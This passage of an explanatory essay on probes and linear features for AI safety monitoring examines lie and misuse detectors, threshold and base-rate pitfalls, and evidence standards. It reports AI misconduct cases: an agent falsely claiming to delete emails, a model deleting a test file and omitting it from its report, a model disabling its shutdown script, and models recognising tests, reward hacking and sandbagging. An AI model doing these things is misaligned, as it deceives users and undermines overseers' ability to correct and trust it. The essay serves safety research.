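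These problems affect actual benchmarks. In an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset, the user asked a question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it had done so deliberately. That is closer to a refusal than to a lie. (Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the dataset.)

One way around the difficulty is to label statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. These are easier to label than deception, but doing so still requires knowing what the model believes in that context. Another is to use the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive. Deceptive responses without a written intention would then be labeled honest, so the labels couldn't be used to test whether a probe detects them.

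The definition of a lie can also depend on the monitor's purpose. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts a flat-earther persona's claims as lies because they contradict what the default assistant would say. This definition suits a monitor that protects users from false information, since users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. But a developer who wants to catch only models with hidden aims would consider every alarm on the persona's claims a false positive.

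### Detecting dangerous requests

Misuse is easier to label than deception because an expert can judge a request without knowing what the model believes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main difficulty was prompt length, because they trained the probes on short prompts but a user can send Gemini a million-token prompt that is mostly harmless code.

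The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 form a harmful request. If the harmful tokens score 5 and the others −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead gives 5. But in a prompt this long, a harmless token may also score 5 by chance, and one such token is enough to cause a false alarm.

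Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of combining the scores:

- An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve the most weight.
- A MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, takes the highest-scoring token for each set, and adds up the results.
- A rolling probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages.

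If all ten tokens in a window are weighted equally, one harmless token that scores 5 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.4, while ten harmful tokens that each score 5 give an average of 5. The rolling probe can therefore detect a short harmful passage without flagging every stray token with a high score.

The table compares these probes with Gemini models that received the prompt and an instruction to classify it. The last column combines the errors on nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as missed attacks.

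| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
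| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The average-score and attention probes missed only 10 to 14 percent of short attacks, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed how badly they fail on long ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with an error of 2.38 percent, but was 22 times as expensive.

The rolling probe came close to the two better language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also used the probe to classify the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8 percent of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars overlap considerably. Google has used these findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini. Efforts to defeat a monitor can degrade it, and Kramár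 and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements do little to prevent this.

Good results also depend on the harmless examples in the training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of several open models, using ordinary requests and one set of harmful ones. The classifiers were more than 98 percent accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests they caught at most 43 percent, and in one case none.

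A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar data, usually with more than 95 percent accuracy. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content in the requests but kept their form, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless versions. When the researchers also reworded them, the classifiers classed most of them as harmless. In a separate test, the classifiers flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

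These results show that the classifiers had learned the style and vocabulary of the harmful datasets. They don't show that every misuse probe does this, because little in the training data required the classifiers to learn anything else. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on harmless cybersecurity questions as well as attacks. The rolling probe wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of new harmless cybersecurity questions, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than Gemini 2.5 Flash (14.1 percent).

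Adding an instruction for the model can also improve a probe. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a short request to classify the message after the user's text, read the probe at the end of that request, and then removed the request so that it didn't change the model's reply. The added request raised average AUROC by three to four points in two of the three models, on datasets left out of each probe's training data. Asking the model to label the message "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", but naming the real categories helped at strict thresholds, where a deployed monitor has to operate.

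### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a monitor uses a single threshold, usually one that flags very few harmless cases. A detector with a higher AUROC than another can still perform worse at the threshold used.

Suppose one detector gives half of all lies a higher score than any honest reply, and scores the other half at random. Its AUROC is 0.75, and it catches just over half of the lies at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A second detector scores every lie above 95 percent of honest replies but below the remaining 5 percent. Its AUROC is 0.95, but it catches no lies at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, because the top 1 percent of honest replies all score higher than the lies.

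Al Zami and colleagues found large losses of this kind in practice. They tested six detectors on four models, setting the threshold separately for each dataset to flag 1 percent of its honest answers. No detector caught more than 47 percent of the lies on average in any model, and the probe trained on instruction pairs caught 32 percent in Llama.

The threshold may also come from the wrong data. The probe that scored .936 on false denials of knowledge mostly gave the lies higher scores than the honest answers in the same dataset. But it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which was set using answers to ordinary requests.

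In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure, for example with an order from a supposed authority or a broken file. A language model then compared each agent's report with the log of its actions and labelled false claims as falsification. One agent ran out of permitted searches, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted them all.

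To detect such runs, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of a small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the transcripts. They tested the probe on runs by Gemini agents, so it used activations from a model reading about the lie rather than from the model that told it. The probe's AUROC for falsification was 0.979. It caught all 37 falsifying runs at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, but 21 (56.8 percent) at 2 percent and only 7 (18.9 percent) at 1 percent. These percentages are uncertain because there were so few runs. For 21 out of 37, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 41 to 71 percent.

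### How many alarms are real

The number of false alarms also depends on how rare deception is. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 57 percent of deceptive runs and flags 2 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 are deceptive, and the monitor catches 57 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 1,998 of them.

Only 1 alarm in 36 is real. In the benchmark's test set, 37 of the 332 runs involved falsification, so the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 21 true alarms and about 6 false ones. The detector looks far more useful on the test set only because deception is over a hundred times as common there.

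If 1 run in 1,000 is deceptive, at least half of the monitor's alarms will be real only if it flags no more than 57 of the 99,900 harmless runs, a false-positive rate of 0.057 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below that, researchers would have to test the monitor on more than 5,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, and Zhang and colleagues had 295.

The calculation above also assumes that 2 percent is the rate per run, but Zhang and colleagues set it per neutral turn, and an agent takes many turns. If false alarms occurred independently, the chance of at least one in a harmless run of 20 turns would be

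1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33,

so the monitor would flag about a third of harmless runs. In 100,000 runs, that would mean about 33,000 false alarms.

The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic. If the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs, a harmless run scores higher than a falsifying one in 2.1 percent of pairs. At the 2 percent threshold, 43 percent of falsifying runs scored too low to be flagged, and any flagged harmless run must have scored higher than all of them. So at most 0.021/0.43, or about 5 percent, of harmless runs can have been flagged. Either the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs, or the turns used to set the threshold scored higher than those in the test. A 5 percent rate would still mean about 5,000 false alarms for 57 true ones. A developer would have to test whole runs to find the actual false alarm rate.

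A monitor with many false alarms can still be a useful first filter. With 2,055 alarms in 100,000 runs, a more expensive model or a person has to examine only about 2 percent of them. But this second check can't catch the 43 deceptive runs that the probe missed.

### When the model changes

Developers often update a model and may keep the old probe and threshold. Shire and Kim measured how this affects probes that detect harmful prompts, using 16 pairs of public models from before and after an update. They set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts on the old model and kept it for the new one.

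The tests had two phases, each with nine combinations of update and dataset. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine combinations in the first phase and in two in the second. In one other case it fell to half or less, which makes a monitor more likely to miss harmful prompts. The phases used different kinds of update and different prompt formats, so comparing them can't show which kinds of update are riskiest. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

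An equal shift in all the scores can produce this result. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold 2.33 above their average flags 1 percent of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the old threshold is only 1.03 above the new average and flags about 15 percent. Harmful prompts also score 1.3 higher, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Real updates changed the spread of the scores as well as their average. When Shire and Kim accounted for both, they could calculate the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90 percent of cases.

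A check based on AUROC therefore misses most of these failures. Across the layers tested in the first phase, it detected 1.9 percent of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimates the new rate from the scores of stored harmless prompts detected 91.8 percent of those cases, and raised no alarm in 89.8 percent of the cases without such a change.

The developer can restore the false-positive rate without new labels by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold so that 1 percent of them exceed it. This brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases of the first phase. But the stored prompts have to resemble what users currently send. Shire and Kim cite another study of model updates, in which resetting the threshold worked only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those originally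 used to validate it.

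## How much evidence each safety use needs

How much evidence a linear feature needs depends on how people use it and what happens when it is wrong. For example, a probe that misses half of all lies is a poor monitor, but it can still help a researcher find transcripts worth reading.

| Use | Required checks | Optional checks | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | A follow-up experiment that doesn't rely on the same feature | Almost everything else | A few wasted experiments |
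| Sorting cases for review | A comparison with simple baselines at the number of cases reviewers can read; a random sample of the remaining cases | Untrained networks, causal tests | Wasted reading time; missed cases, unless the sample or another method catches them |
| Acting as the only monitor | Detection and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold on realistic inputs; tests on new kinds of case and on attempts at evasion; new tests after each model update | Causal tests | Nothing else catches the cases it misses |
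| Changing behaviour during a test | Control vectors, a strength chosen on separate data, side effects, evidence that the intended belief or trait changed | High AUROC | The model looks safer or more dangerous than it is |
| Supporting a claim that a property is absent | Evidence that the feature would have appeared if the property were present, including in unfamiliar forms; agreement from other methods | A low false-positive rate | A developer may release a dangerous model |

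A researcher looking for ideas can use almost any direction, because the next experiment will show whether each idea is right. That experiment needs evidence from a different source, since reading the same direction again could repeat the first mistake.

A monitor only has to predict, so a probe could give useful alarms even if it works equally well on an untrained network, although a text classifier might then be simpler. A steering vector must pass the causal tests but doesn't need a high AUROC, since directions that detect well often steer badly.

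### Why an alarm is stronger evidence than silence

Suppose a probe flags a share s of the cases that have some property and a share f of those that don't. Each reading changes the odds that the property is present:

- An alarm multiplies the odds by s/f.
- Silence multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f).

If a probe catches 60 percent of real cases and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others, an alarm multiplies the odds that a case is real by 60, which raises a starting probability of 10 percent to 87 percent. The absence of an alarm multiplies the odds by about 0.4, which lowers the probability from 10 percent to only 4.3 percent. For one reading without an alarm to lower it to 0.1 percent, the probe would have to catch about 99.1 percent of real cases. Even showing with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 99 percent would take 299 known cases without a miss.

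To be useful as an alarm, a probe only needs to predict reliably on the inputs it will meet. If the rates of 0.6 and 0.01 hold on those inputs, the factor of 60 is correct whatever the probe is reading. Silence is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how often the probe would detect the particular kind of case that worries the developer, and there may be no known examples of that kind. The probe could miss such a case if the model represents the property in another layer, in a non-linear form, or at tokens the probe doesn't read. More silent readings don't rule this out, because the probe can miss every case for the same reason.

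Anthropic ran into such a blind spot while preparing the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. A tool that translates activations into short descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader at about 10 percent of tokens. A sparse autoencoder found features related to rule-breaking but none for graders. Anthropic suspected that the autoencoder's set of features was too limited, and did not take the missing feature as evidence that the model wasn't thinking about a grader.

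A claim that a property is absent needs positive controls, which are models or situations known to have the property. Researchers can use them to check that the feature appears when the property is present.

### Is success on a task enough?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should judge methods by how well they do on objective tasks connected to a safety goal. They recommend trying prompting, probing and steering first, and developing more complicated methods only if those fail.

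Their best argument comes from their own experience. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress largely by reconstruction error, but could not say what a smaller error was good for. They learned more by testing their prediction that probes built from a few dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become better at recognising tests. In an audit of the model, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

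Sometimes a researcher doesn't need access to activations. In some runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The case for a stricter standard is that a task covers only the situations someone thought to include. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for explanations to be identifiable, meaning that the evidence leaves only one candidate. Otherwise, two explanations can fit every test and still predict different results on the next input. For example, a direction for truth and a direction for obedience give different results once the model is told to lie. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that safety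 guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. If a model hides its aims, the first input unlike the tests could also be its first chance to do serious harm.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues accept that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by recognising only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as tools for prediction and control, and does not require a single true account of the network.

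One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post criticized the pragmatic approach, arguing that it is nearly impossible to foresee how the most important discoveries will come about. That is a reason to fund open-ended research, but it has little bearing on whether to trust a particular probe.

For sorting transcripts, both sides could accept the same comparison with simple baselines, but they differ more over steering. A pragmatist could say that steering repaired the test, because the rise from 0 to 8 percent exposed behaviour that the original test had missed. A stricter auditor would ask whether the vector removed the model's belief that it was being tested or made it less cautious in general, since either could raise the rate.

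Nanda and colleagues and stricter auditors disagree most about claims that a model is not deceptive, because no benchmark can include kinds of deception that nobody has discovered. Nanda and colleagues point to experiments in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. A stricter auditor would ask why a goal that arose by accident should look the same inside the model as one planted deliberately. Only a far more complete explanation of the model could settle this, and Nanda and colleagues consider near-complete explanations far out of reach. For now, the stricter standard rules out claiming that deception is absent on internal evidence alone. That is reasonable given the harm an error could do, but it would be needlessly strict for choosing which transcripts to read.

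### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show linear features in several of these roles. For most of Claude Mythos 5's post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript for dishonesty, emotions, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Claude grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

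A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which a coding agent had used a reference solution from the project's history without telling the user. The label had no obvious connection to the problem, but this matters little when a person reads the transcript. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but never trained directly on probe scores. Doing so could teach a model to hide the behaviour from the probe instead of stopping it.

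Measuring whether a model recognises tests proved harder. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the tool that translates activations into words to simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing. The tool found signs of awareness of being tested in 7.6 percent of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in the text. As a control, Anthropic applied the tool to about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions and found such signs in only seven. False alarms were therefore rare in those sessions, though Anthropic notes that they might be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A linear probe, built from prompts with and without a statement that the situation was a test, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the tool.

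For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures:

- It scored 300 tokens from each transcript along three contrastive directions, took the highest score on each relative to scores in real coding sessions, and averaged the results.
- It translated the same 300 activations into words and counted how many descriptions mentioned a test.
- It asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation was a test.

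All three measures showed high rates of awareness in the simulated conversations, but they often disagreed about individual transcripts. Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different aspects of awareness, or may be noisy or flawed. Because they disagree so often, a low score on one measure is weak evidence that the model thought a conversation was real.

Anthropic also studied whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. It took an early version of Mythos Preview and subtracted vectors for recognising tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. It used roughly the highest strength that rarely produced strange outputs. The control vectors came from pairs of unrelated sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and another about a train leaving. Subtracting the test-related vectors made the model mention tests less often and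 moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

These controls don't rule out the possibility that the vectors also contained some of the model's wariness about harmful requests. That would explain why the largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Subtracting a vector for harmfulness, built from examples unrelated to testing, would have helped to show whether this was the cause.

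The direction of a steering effect can also mislead. When Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for login credentials, Anthropic steered with a feature for "unsafe and risky code". Reducing the feature made the model search less and do the task by ordinary means instead. Increasing it also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue more often. Someone who tried only one setting could easily have misjudged what the feature does.

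A study of how awareness of graders affected a version of Mythos 5 used both steering and changes to the training prompts. Subtracting vectors for this awareness made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. These habits also became rarer when Anthropic rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, but awareness of graders fell only modestly. Awareness was therefore one cause of the habits, but probably not the only one. The prompt experiment is a useful check on the steering experiment because it didn't depend on a steering vector.

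Anthropic remained "fairly confident" that it could test Mythos 5 for major alignment problems, despite the model's high rates of test awareness. The limited effects of steering were only one reason. Anthropic also had realistic test data from its own use of Claude, and earlier models had behaved after release much as Anthropic expected from their tests.

For the cards for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic used natural-language descriptions of activations to look for gaps between what a model represented and what it wrote. The activations came from early versions of both models. The descriptions can help reviewers decide what to look for, but they are weak evidence about what the finished models lack. Anthropic had found in Mythos Preview that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

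Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports no significant misalignment concerns from this analysis, but it raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the models' behaviour in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also checked for sandbagging by having a model grade transcripts, without using activations.

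### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants a direction for "the model believes it is being tested". Everything in this example is invented, including the numbers.

The developer writes 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe the same situation with and without a statement that it is a test, then computes the difference between the two sets' mean activations at one layer. The resulting direction classifies new pairs with an AUROC of 0.97. But a classifier that only counts words scores 0.96, and the same method scores 0.94 on untrained networks. The high score is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model represents the situation as a test.

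The developer needs examples that don't mention tests, so it takes realistic office tasks and makes half of them look artificial, with placeholder names and suspiciously convenient files. After each conversation, the developer asks the model how likely it was to be a test, and keeps only the conversations with answers above 80 percent or below 20 percent. On these, the direction scores 0.84, compared with 0.68 for word counts and 0.77 for a language model that reads the transcript. The model's answers are imperfect labels, but the direction now detects something that the other two methods miss.

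Many safety tests involve harmful requests, so harmfulness is an obvious confound. When the developer makes some requests harmful but keeps the setting equally realistic, the score moves by 0.40 of the gap between tests and real tasks, compared with 0.03 for neutral rewording. The developer then builds a new direction from data in which harmful requests are equally common in tests and real tasks. With this direction, the shift falls to 0.06 of the gap and the AUROC falls to 0.82. The developer uses this second direction from here on.

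The evidence is sufficient for using the direction to suggest hypotheses. Many of the transcripts that score highest on it contain obviously fake phone numbers, which suggests that these numbers make the model suspect a test. When the developer replaces them with realistic ones, the model's average estimate of the probability that it is being tested falls from 62 to 45 percent. This confirms the hypothesis without relying on the direction.

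**The direction is acceptable for sorting cases if the developer also checks a random sample of the conversations it doesn't flag.** The developer chooses a threshold that flags 45 percent of the conversations the model represents as tests and 1 percent of those it represents as real. Suppose the model represents 3,000 of the 10,000 conversations in a safety evaluation as tests. The direction flags 1,350 of these and 70 others, so 95 percent of its flags are correct. If the language model flags the same number of conversations, 70 percent of its flags are correct.

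The probe is not accurate enough to be the only monitor. The developer wants to discard the flagged conversations automatically and report the rest as showing how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. But the model considered 1,650 of the 8,580 remaining conversations to be tests. Discarding the flagged ones reduces the share of such conversations only from 30 to 19 percent.

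**Changing behaviour during a test can support a limited conclusion.** In 5,000 artificial-looking scenarios, subtracting the direction raises the rate of misbehaviour from 1.0 to 2.6 percent. With 20 control vectors that disturb the model's predictions equally, the rate stays between 0.8 and 1.4 percent. The developer then repeats the experiment with realistic versions of the same scenarios, which the model already considers real. If subtracting the direction just made the model less cautious, misbehaviour should rise here too, but it barely changes, from 2.9 to 3.0 percent.

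The developer can conclude that recognising tests makes this model behave better, but not that the 2.6 percent rate will hold after release. Steering only lowered the model's average estimate of the chance that it was being tested from 70 to 35 percent, and real users will bring situations the scenarios don't cover.

**Absence is not established.** The developer writes more realistic tests and wants to announce that the model can't recognise them, because the direction flags only 1 percent, the same rate as for conversations the model treats as real. As a positive control, the developer trains five copies of the model to recognise tests from different clues, such as the format of a date. The direction flags 30 to 50 percent of tests in three copies but only 1 percent in the other two, so the low rate on the new tests doesn't show that the model can't recognise them.

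If these copies are a fair guide, which is a generous assumption, the direction would have a 40 percent chance of showing no sign of recognition even if the model recognised every test. The negative result therefore lowers the probability that the model recognises the new tests only from 30 percent to about 15 percent. The developer can report that this method found no sign of recognition, as long as it also reports the two copies in which the method failed.
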